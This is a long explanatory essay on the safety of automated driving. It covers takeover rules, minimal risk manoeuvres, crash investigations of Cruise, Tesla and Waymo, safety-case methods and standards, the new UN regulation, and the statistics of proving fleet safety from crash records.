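The system keeps driving while it waits. It cuts off any film or game on the car's own screens and tells the driver to take the wheel. Within four seconds the warning must become more insistent and, if the car is moving, include something the driver can feel, such as vibration. Touching the wheel ends automated driving only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance from the direction of their gaze. If the driver does not respond, the system must wait at least ten seconds after the demand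 before starting the minimal risk manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure, in which case it may start at once. During the manoeuvre the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s².

The next table combines these figures with the minimum sensor range. The distances in its last three columns are for a car that holds its speed for the whole ten seconds, although the regulation allows it to slow down.

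| Speed | Minimum sensor range | Distance covered in 10 s | Distance to stop at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 90 km/h | 75 m | 250 m | 78 m | 328 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

At every speed, the car travels much farther in ten seconds than its sensors are required to reach. At 130 km/h, roadworks that first come into view at 150 m are only about four seconds away. The regulation allows the driver at least ten seconds to respond, so the system must be able to slow down or stop for the roadworks itself. The transition demand works well for a known exit or gradually worsening weather. The system has to handle obstacles that appear suddenly, even if its maker lists them as outside the ODD.

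Most people need less than ten seconds to take back control. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Many such experiments place an obstacle ahead, which hurries people. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph to take over when there was no emergency. The median was about 4.6 seconds for people who had only been monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Under the UN rules, the car could already have stopped by the time the slowest driver took over.

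Drivers may also steer poorly at first after taking back the wheel. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) reported in *Transition to manual* that simulator drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. That worries me less on a straight, empty road than in dense traffic, but a system often hands over because conditions have become difficult. Carmakers could reduce the problem by slowing the car while the system waits for the driver to take over, as the rules permit. The experiments cannot show how often real owners will respond late, because volunteers in a simulator know that somebody is studying them and that a crash cannot hurt them.

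### When stopping causes the harm

If nobody takes over, the car must stop in the place its system rates least dangerous. A car that can change lanes may move to the hard shoulder, while one that cannot will normally stop in its own lane. The car switches on its hazard lights and stays put until a human moves it, and the driver must restart the engine before reactivating the system. The regulation calls this a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but the risk is minimal only compared with the car's other options, and only if the system has assessed the situation correctly.

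On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m, reaching around 7 mph. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and published its report in January 2024 with an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the taxi had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and had not recognised that she was underneath it. Pulling out of traffic is a reasonable response to many minor collisions, but here it made her injuries worse. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software so that they would stay still after a crash of this kind.

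This was a Level 4 vehicle in a city, so the UN lane-keeping rules did not govern it, but they rest on the same assumption. They require a response to any collision that a careful driver would recognise, and they leave the system to choose the safest place to stop "under the given circumstances". A lane-keeper that misread a collision could drive on to the hard shoulder with somebody beneath it, and a limit on deceleration would not prevent that. Its designers need to treat the manoeuvre as driving, with its own hazards, and test it accordingly.

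Stopping can also cause harm when many cars do it together. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and driverless taxis run by Waymo stalled at junctions. Waymo said in a blog post that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at once that the workers fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo temporarily suspended the service.

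Each car was behaving cautiously, and a single one waiting at a junction would have been a nuisance at most. The failure arose because the same event affected many cars at once, and they all relied on a limited number of people for help. Motorway lane-keeping systems rely on their own drivers, so they would not queue for help, but one event could still affect many of them. If fog settled on a busy motorway, all the cars with the same visibility limit would ask their drivers to take over within a short time of one another, and those whose drivers failed to respond would stop near one another in poor visibility. Rules for how one car behaves do little to limit this risk, which grows with the number of identical systems on the road.

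### When the driver covers the boundary

Driver assistance avoids most of this machinery because a human is supposed to be driving throughout. Under UN Regulation No. 171, a Level 2 system that detects the edge of its domain informs the driver, goes into stand-by and withdraws its help in a controllable way. UNECE also lets a manufacturer declare boundaries that the system cannot detect, if the manufacturer can justify to the approval authority why this does not affect safe operation. The human driver is there to notice fog that the system misses, whereas an ALKS that cannot detect a limit on visibility could keep driving when it cannot see well enough.

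The arrangement works only while the human is watching, so the system monitors the driver's hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h, it must prompt a driver who has looked away for five seconds to look back at the road. It must make the prompt more insistent within another three seconds, and if that fails, it must begin stopping the car at most ten seconds later. A car going 120 km/h could therefore travel for 18 seconds, or 600 m, with nobody watching before it began to stop.

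Even a good system needs this supervision. Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* describes a test of a hands-free Level 2 feature in California. The car failed to notice another vehicle coming up fast in the next lane and began to move into its path, so the reviewer took the wheel. The reviewer also had trouble seeing in bright sunlight whether the system wanted hands on the wheel, which is a flaw in a system that relies on the driver to know who is doing what. One test drive cannot establish how often such errors happen, but it shows that "the driver remains responsible" can mean having to take over when the system makes a mistake.

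A fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot shows the danger of using driver assistance on roads it was not intended for, without paying attention. Tesla's manuals said Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, was intended for controlled-access highways with an attentive driver, but the cars let people switch it on elsewhere. In 2016, a driver was using Autopilot near Williston, Florida, on a divided highway where other traffic could cross at road level. A lorry turned across his path, neither he nor the car braked, and he died. UN Regulation No. 157 would not have allowed an ALKS to operate there, because it requires a road designed to prevent traffic from cutting across the vehicle's path.

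NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021 and reported on 106 Autopilot crashes the following year. In about a quarter of them, the main factor appeared to be that drivers were using the system where it had known limitations, such as on roads other than limited-access highways, or in rain, snow or ice. In about half, the driver had not responded adequately. NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, including 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit another vehicle or an obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to respond. It concluded that Tesla had combined a weak check on drivers' attention with a system that had few restrictions on its use.

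These crash counts do not measure whether Autopilot crashes more or less often per mile than an unaided driver, but they do show that a limit stated in a manual fails to keep a system inside its domain. Tesla had recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and controls through a software update. NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, partly because updated cars kept crashing and partly because owners had to opt in to some of the changes and could reverse others. If a car can identify the road it is on, its software can keep Autopilot from switching on outside its domain, and I see little reason to leave that boundary to the driver.

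### What is still on sale

Level 3 cars that enforce their own boundaries have reached the market, but by late 2026 the two German carmakers that sold them had stopped fitting the systems to their updated models. Mercedes-Benz offered its system, Drive Pilot, in Germany from May 2022. It first worked at up to 60 km/h and later at up to 95 km/h, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, a Czech report from November 2026. The American version was limited to approved motorways, good weather, daylight and 40 mph. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class and EQS this year, and its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, conceded that the system had come too early and that its narrow operating conditions gave customers too little benefit. It had been the only such system in personal cars in the United States, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving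 System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*.

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 had a similar history. It went on sale in March 2024 for an extra €6,000 and worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h. BMW dropped it from the 7 Series update of spring 2026 because of limited customer benefit and weak demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. S&P Global (2026) reports that Stellantis shelved its own Level 3 programme in 2025, and that buyers of these systems experienced regular deactivations. Drivers pay for such a system so that they can look away from the road, and it is worth little to them if they often have to take over again.

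China is moving in the other direction, though slowly. It approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for pilot operation in parts of Beijing and Chongqing. One of them, made by Changan, may drive itself only in congested traffic, in a single lane and at up to 50 km/h (TechNode, 2025). Changan's Deepal brand put 46 cars on the road in Chongqing that month, but private customers could not buy them (Caixin Global, 2025). A second round of pilot approvals was still under way in October 2026 (Global Times, *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows*, 2026). By then the government had published its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, GB 44721-2026 (TechNode, *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public*, 2026).

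Carmakers are trying to widen the domain. BYD has a permit to test Level 3 driving at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). Mercedes is working on a version of Drive Pilot for 130 km/h and a wider range of weather, with no launch date. Meanwhile, it is promoting a Level 2 system that also works in cities but requires drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, according to InsideEVs' *Mercedes' Answer To Tesla FSD Requires Hands On The Wheel*. Mercedes can offer this system on many more roads than Drive Pilot because drivers have to keep watching the road.

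## How a safety case is built for a narrow function

A carmaker that has written an ODD for its lane-keeping system, and built the car to stay inside it, still has to persuade other people that the result is safe enough. To build a safety case, its engineers divide one broad claim into narrower ones until a test, a calculation or a record can support each of them. For the illustrative lane-keeper, which may drive on motorways at up to 110 km/h in moderate rain but not in the dark, the broad claim might be:

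Version 1.0 of the lane-keeping system is free of unreasonable risk when it operates within its ODD.

The claim names a version because a software update could make the old evidence irrelevant. The maker also has to define "unreasonable" before it collects any evidence, or it will be tempted to choose a limit that the results meet. Suppose the maker and the regulator accept at most one injury from unintended lane departures in every 100 million hours of use. All figures in this example are invented, except those that come from a standard.

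### Claims, arguments and evidence

The London consultancy Adelard developed a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the camera finds the lane markings in moderate rain". The evidence might be the results of 400 hours of driving in the rain. The argument explains why those results support the claim, for instance that the 400 hours included worn paint and heavy spray in realistic proportions. Engineers often leave the argument out because they think the connection is obvious, and a reviewer then cannot tell what they assumed.

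Tim Kelly and colleagues at the University of York developed the main alternative, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in the 1990s. It calls claims "goals" and draws them as rectangles. Parallelograms hold the strategies that divide one goal into several, circles hold the evidence, which GSN calls "solutions", and boxes with rounded ends hold the context. A small diamond under a goal means that nobody has supported it yet. Part of the lane-keeper's case, written as an outline, would look like this:

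- Goal 1: The lane-keeper is free of unreasonable risk within its ODD.
  - Context: the ODD, the software version and the agreed limit on injuries
  - Strategy: argue over each hazard
    - Goal 2: Unintended lane departures are rare enough.
      - Strategy: argue separately over faults and insufficient performance
        - Goal 3: Faults in the steering seldom cause a departure.
          - Solution: report on tests with deliberately disabled parts
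        - Goal 4: The system seldom misjudges the lane when nothing is broken. (No support yet)

A reader can see that Goal 4 has nothing beneath it, but neither notation can show whether the disabled-parts report is any good or whether two strategies overlap. A reviewer looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. For example, Goal 3 would have a defeater if the steering tests all took place at 60 km/h, because the ODD allows 110 km/h.

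### From hazards to requirements

The next table divides the broad claim by hazard. Each hazard leads to a requirement on the car, and each requirement needs evidence.

| Hazard | Requirement | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car leaves its lane unintentionally | Correct a drift before a wheel crosses the line | Fault analysis, track tests, sampled motorway driving | The test routes had fresher paint than most motorways |
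| The car gets too close to the vehicle ahead | Keep a gap that allows for hard braking | Brake tests, simulated cut-ins | Simulated drivers cut in more gently than real ones |
| The car stops where traffic may hit it | Leave the running lane if there is a safe path | Trials of the minimal risk manoeuvre | The trials took place in light traffic |
| The driver takes control before being ready | Check the driver's attention before releasing control | Trials with volunteers | The volunteers expected a takeover |

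The division works only if the list of hazards is complete, so the case needs a separate claim that it is complete, with a record of how the engineers searched for hazards and who took part. Engineers of critical systems tend to make mistakes at this stage. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide the traditional process into eight steps, from describing the system's environment to assembling the final case. They report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the failures to the requirements themselves or to the hazard analysis behind them. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the designers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single-sensor fault. A lane-keeper's reviewers should therefore spend much of their time on the first column of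 the table, even though the test reports in the third will be much longer.

### When a part fails

If one lane departure in twenty injures someone, as in the earlier calculation, a limit of one injury in 100 million hours allows one departure in 5 million hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Departures caused by faults and those caused by insufficient performance must together stay within that rate.

ISO 26262, the standard on functional safety in road vehicles, deals with faults. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (0 to 3), for exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (0 to 4), and for controllability (0 to 3, where 3 is the hardest to control). The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. The standard gives the levels in a table, but if none of the ratings is zero, adding them gives the same result. A total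 of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Events with a lower total need only ordinary quality management.

Losing steering control at motorway speed can kill, so severity scores 3. Cars spend much of their time on motorways, so exposure scores 4. A driver who is watching a film will probably not catch the wheel in time, so controllability scores 3. Together, these scores mean the lane-keeper needs ASIL D. For driver assistance, an engineer might assume the driver is watching the road and rate controllability at 2, and the same steering fault would then need only ASIL C. Evidence that drivers don't watch the road would be a defeater for that lower rating.

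For ASIL D, the standard suggests a target of less than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. That would use only 5% of the lane-keeper's allowance. Makers usually get there with duplicate parts. Suppose the car has two steering channels, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of both failing in the same hour is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both channels, such as water in a shared connector, the rate is about

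0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour,

which is ten times the target. The argument depends far more on the independence of the two channels than on the reliability of either, so the case needs evidence about wiring, power supplies and shared software. Software faults do not wear in at a measurable rate as hardware faults do. For those the standard relies on disciplined design, review and testing, and the safety case can only argue that such work makes serious bugs unlikely.

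### When nothing is broken

Spray that hides a painted line is outside the scope of ISO 26262 because no part has failed. ISO 21448 covers such cases, along with foreseeable misuse, under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) shows the same widening of scope. MISRA's 2019 guidelines covered only the safety case for ISO 26262. Its working group published a separate argument for SOTIF in 2020 and is now working out what a case for Levels 4 and 5 needs.

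ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers search for "triggering conditions", such as spray or a line of old tar that looks like paint, and change the system or restrict its ODD until the risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable. They then need evidence that few unknown hazardous scenarios remain. This is harder because they may not anticipate cases like the street art that a network labelled as a bus.

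Some geometry turns the hazard into a requirement. Take a car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a lane 3.6 m wide, which leaves 0.85 m on each side. If the car points one degree away from the direction of the lane at 110 km/h (30.6 m/s), it drifts sideways at

30.6 × sin 1° = 0.53 m/s

and reaches the line in about 1.6 seconds. The engineers might allow half a second for the system to notice that it has misjudged the lane and the remaining 1.1 seconds to steer back. A larger heading error would leave less time, so they would also have to justify one degree as the worst case.

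### The learned lane detector

The lane detector in this car is a neural network. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), published in 2021 by Hawkins, Habli and colleagues at York, describes a method for assuring such components. The method has six stages, and each produces its own part of the safety case in GSN.

The engineers begin by working out what the rest of the car needs from the detector and turning this into requirements that a tester can measure. If the camera takes 20 images a second, the requirement might be that the detector never misplaces a line by more than 20 cm in more than ten successive images, which is half a second. This is much more useful than a figure for accuracy per image, because the detector's errors are not independent. If they were, a detector that is wrong in one image out of a hundred would be wrong ten times in a row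 with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. But the spray that hides the line in one image is still there in the next.

In the third stage, the engineers justify the data. AMLAS requires data that are relevant to the ODD, complete enough to cover it, accurately labelled and suitably balanced. Images from dry Californian freeways would fail the relevance requirement for a car sold in Germany. The engineers then train the network and record why they chose that design. Next, they verify it with data that the developers have not used to train or tune it. Otherwise the developers could fit the network to the test data, even unintentionally. The final stage checks the detector inside the whole car, where vibration or a dirty windscreen may produce images unlike any in the data.

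Even then, the maker would struggle to show that the detector alone meets the remaining allowance of 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ departures per hour, because demonstrating so low a rate would take an enormous amount of test driving. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that if engineers can give only weak assurance for one component, the design generally needs another to compensate, such as a guard that performs strongly assured checks while the system runs. Suppose the detector makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the maker adds a guard that misses one such error in 1,000. Together they would let through one error in 10 million hours, which fits the allowance. A second camera would make a poor guard, because the same spray would blind both. Spray would not blind a precise map combined with satellite positioning, but the combination could be wrong wherever workers had moved the lanes since the last survey.

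### A checklist of things to argue about

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, covers the safety case as a whole. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University led the drafting. Makers must give a structured argument that covers a long list of topics, including the ODD and what happens when the car leaves it, machine learning, maintenance, people outside the car, and the tools used to build it. For many topics, the standard lists examples of hazards and past mistakes, and makers must address each one or explain why it does not apply. The standard does not set a minimum number of test miles or require a particular type of sensor.

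The long lists help because teams often overlook the same things, but they also make it easy to write a sentence for each prompt without much thought. UL 4600 therefore requires an independent assessment and requires makers to attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to claims in the case. One indicator for the lane-keeper could be the number of times a wheel touches the line per 10,000 hours. If the number rises above its limit, the corresponding claim is false or in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

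### What the new UN regulation requires

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UNECE body, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in general, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the European Union and Japan. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a template that each country may put into its own law.

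News reports disagreed about when the rules would take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) both said in about one month. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the secretary of the UN working party expected January 2027. The treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to the parties on 30 July supports the later date. Under the notice, Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted and enter into force after six months, on about 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. The vote established GTR No. 26, which has no equivalent date because each country now follows its own process, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains.

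Both versions apply to Level 3 and above. The draft's central principle, as worded in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, is that a system must be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". To show this, the maker needs an audited safety management system for finding and handling risks throughout the product's life. It also submits a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. It tests the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and must show that the simulator is a credible substitute for the road. The cars must carry equipment that records safety data, and after launch the maker monitors them and reports significant safety events to the authorities.

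These rules set few fixed thresholds. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. UN Regulation No. 157, by contrast, gives a formula for cut-ins, which a regulator could write because motorway lane-keeping is a limited task. The new rules must also cover buses, lorries and city taxis, and no single table of distances would suit them all.

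That requires a lot of judgement. A proposal for the guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let makers interpret the "competent and careful" driver using a model of a human driver, data on a population of drivers, or rules of good behaviour, without presuming that any approach is better. Two makers could then compare similar cars with quite different hypothetical drivers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the draft GTR's "center of gravity" and notes that authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. Authorities need considerable expertise to know when to request these.

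The wording of Regulation No. 185 also needs work. The car must confirm that a human is "suitably engaged" before it hands over control, and four countries and a European road-safety group have proposed a clearer definition of that term. In September 2026, the UK listed requirements that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. Japan has asked for separate discussion of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task, because investigators may be unable to find out why one crashed. GlobalAutoRegs lists all three documents. The drafting group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029.

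The European Union already had rules of this kind for fully automated vehicles. According to a recital to its Regulation 2022/1426, these systems are so complex that performance tests need to be supplemented with documents showing that the system is "free of unreasonable safety risks to vehicle occupants and other road users". The regulation also requires a safety management system. It covers vehicles that can drive without a human standing by, so it does not apply to the Level 3 lane-keeper. It was amended in March 2026 by *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) and remains in force.

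The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving systems. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on an update to its voluntary guidance, and one proposed chapter covers safety cases.

### Enlarging the domain

Suppose the maker now wants its lane-keeper to work at night. It would have to change one row of the ODD, the lower limit on light, but the ODD is part of the context for almost every claim in the safety case. The engineers would have to check each of those claims to see whether it depended on daylight.

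If the operational design domain were extended to night driving, the analysis of the steering motors would mostly still hold. The claims about the lane detector would need new support, because headlights reflect off wet tar, and worn paint has little contrast in the dark. There would also be new hazards, such as a broken-down car without lights. The engineers would have to re-examine the evidence on drivers, since people who took over promptly at noon may be slower at two in the morning. They would also have to test darkness combined with rain.

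An average can conceal the problem. Say that the detector and its guard together let through one departure in 10 million hours by day and one in a million by night. If 5% of driving is at night, the overall rate is

0.95 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.45 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

which is within the allowance of 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. At 20% it would be 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, and the system would fail without any change to the car. Even at 5%, each hour at night is ten times as dangerous as an hour by day. The maker has to argue either that this is acceptable or that the system should drive more slowly in the dark.

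If the engineers retrain the network with added night images, the new network may make daytime mistakes that the old one did not. The earlier daytime test results may therefore not hold for it. The engineers can rerun the same tests, but the more often they do, the more they risk tuning the network to those tests.

Shrinking an ODD can also require new arguments. If the maker lowers the rain limit, the driver will have to take over more often, and each handover carries risk.

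### School buses and a claim that failed

Waymo's driverless taxis show how evidence from the road can cast doubt on a claim in a safety case. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo taxi driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. More incidents in Austin followed, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026. Waymo said nobody had been injured.

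Waymo had described its approach to safety cases in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023), where the top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. It has not published the complete case, so outsiders cannot tell which part the incidents contradicted. But a case for a city taxi needs a claim that the car obeys the law around school buses, and these incidents were strong evidence against it. They also cast doubt on the claim that Waymo could tell when it had fixed such a fault. An excellent overall crash record would not outweigh the evidence against either claim, because encounters with school buses are a tiny part of all driving and a car can pass many buses illegally before it hits a child.

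The domain had also grown, as Waymo had opened to the public in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, so this was its first autumn term there. The expansion may not have caused the failures, since Waymo already drove in other cities with school buses. But it raises the question of whether any new city's buses, roads and school timetables differ from those in the earlier evidence.

Much of the evidence from Austin came from cameras on the school buses. A car that misjudges a stop arm may record an uneventful trip, so a maker that relies on its own logs can miss the errors its system does not recognise. The UN rules require in-service monitoring, and the drafting group is looking for good indicators. The European Commission reported on a test of two indicators using American data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better one, the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 on a scale where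 1 means it always ranks a crash as more dangerous than normal driving and 0.5 is no better than chance. This indicator is useful for rear-end collisions, but it may miss a car illegally passing a school bus because the road ahead of the car may be clear.

Regulators also have to decide when a problem in service becomes a breach. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed treating a problem as an unreasonable risk only if analysis of its frequency and severity within the declared ODD supports that conclusion. This would prevent a recall over every late lane change. When events are rare, though, regulators would need to act before they had enough cases to measure frequency, and harm as severe as hitting a child justifies doing so.

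### Looking for reasons to believe

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People trying to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret doubtful results in its favour. She wants engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe, starting early enough to change the design. A separate team that writes the safety case after the car is finished can do little except defend the existing design.

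Leveson is right about the danger, and listing test results under a claim does not protect against it. In response, Bloomfield and Rushby advocate a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. They want a case to be "indefeasible", meaning that the engineers have looked thoroughly for defeaters and no remaining doubt could change the decision. The engineers record each defeater and how they answered it, so a later reader can see what they considered. They may also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe.

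The method also requires evidence that can distinguish a true claim from a false one. Suppose an engineer begins with even odds that the lane detector is good enough. A day's driving on a dry motorway would go well with a probability of 99% if the detector is good and 95% if it is not. When it does go well, the probability that the detector is good rises only to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) = 51%.

A test with worn paint and heavy spray might have a pass rate of 90% for a good detector and 10% for a bad one. A pass then raises the probability to

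0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%.

A team with confirmation bias will tend to collect data from dry days. The calculation shows this if someone honestly estimates how often a bad detector would pass. Calculating the whole case this way and reporting a final probability would be unwise. In 2017, Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined a dozen published techniques for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found that each could give implausible results. The numbers are more useful for choosing the next test.

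### Paper safety

Nimrod XV230, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence two years before the accident, and a careful one should have caught the danger. But the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the case as a paperwork exercise. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified.

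Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", to discourage people from starting with the conclusion. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who knew the aircraft. A carmaker could follow much of this advice by having the engineers who design the lane-keeper write its case, and by listing unsupported goals on the first page. Safety performance indicators help too, because a number that changes every week is harder to ignore. But UL 4600 and the UN rules cover so many topics that a complete case may run to thousands of pages, and few people will read all of it.

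Independent review is the usual remedy for both bias and paperwork. For the Nimrod, the Ministry engaged the defence company QinetiQ as an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to do the job properly. A reviewer needs time, access to the raw evidence, and the authority to refuse approval. Under Regulation No. 185, the approval authority can refuse, but a maker can choose which country to apply in, and the others will recognise the approval. Because the rules set so few fixed thresholds, a maker with a weak case has a reason to look for the least demanding authority.

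## How much evidence driving records can give

A carmaker will eventually have to answer for how often its cars crash, no matter how good its safety case is. A bounded domain makes the crash rate measurable. Operators can log every mile their cars drive on a known kind of road, and the police record human drivers' crashes on the same roads. Dividing crashes by miles gives one rate for the automated cars and another for human drivers.

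The comparison is fair only if both rates describe the same driving. Take an invented city where people have six injury crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs, and do 30% of their driving in the centre. Their average rate is

0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2.

A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre should instead have a benchmark of

0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8.

If the fleet has four injury crashes per million miles, its rate is 25% higher than the first human figure and 17% lower than the second. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe such a shift in San Francisco. An automated taxi service there began in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After its commercial launch, it drove much more in dense districts, so the human crash rate for the places it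 drove was over 30% above the county's.

### A record without deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet may drive a long way without one, and the operator then has to work out what its clean record proves. Suppose that deaths occur independently, at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn). The 95% upper limit on r is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

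e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this to American roads, where people died in 2013 at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet must drive

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. If one person died along the way, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Injuries are much easier to study. RAND, the research organisation where Kalra and Paddock worked, put the rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

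The same formula shows why the maker of the illustrative lane-keeper needed a guard. The allowance for misjudged lanes was 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ departures an hour. Demonstrating that rate would take about 16 million hours of driving without a departure, or 18 years with a hundred test cars running continuously.

All this would show only that a fleet is no worse than people. Proving a modest improvement takes far longer, because a count of random events typically varies by about its square root. Where people would have caused 100 deaths, chance alone typically moves the count by about 10. A fleet that is 20% safer would cause about 80 deaths, a difference of only twice that variation. At the 2013 rate, people drive about nine billion miles for every 100 deaths.

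Scanlon and colleagues object to Kalra and Paddock's benchmark because it counts deaths, whereas a fleet's record counts its own vehicles in crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, there is one death but two vehicles with a fatal crash on their records. The mismatch is large for crashes in general. By Waymo's figures, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate would therefore make a fleet of average safety look about 75% worse than average. The 275 million miles are a good guide to roughly how much driving is needed, but a poor threshold for judging whether a fleet is safe enough.

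### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. It takes the human rates from police records and weights them by where its cars drive. NHTSA requires operators to report the crashes, but Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and does the analysis itself.

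| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Most of the counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's crash count but treat the human rate as exactly known, so they are somewhat too narrow. Waymo plots its own 95% intervals on its charts.

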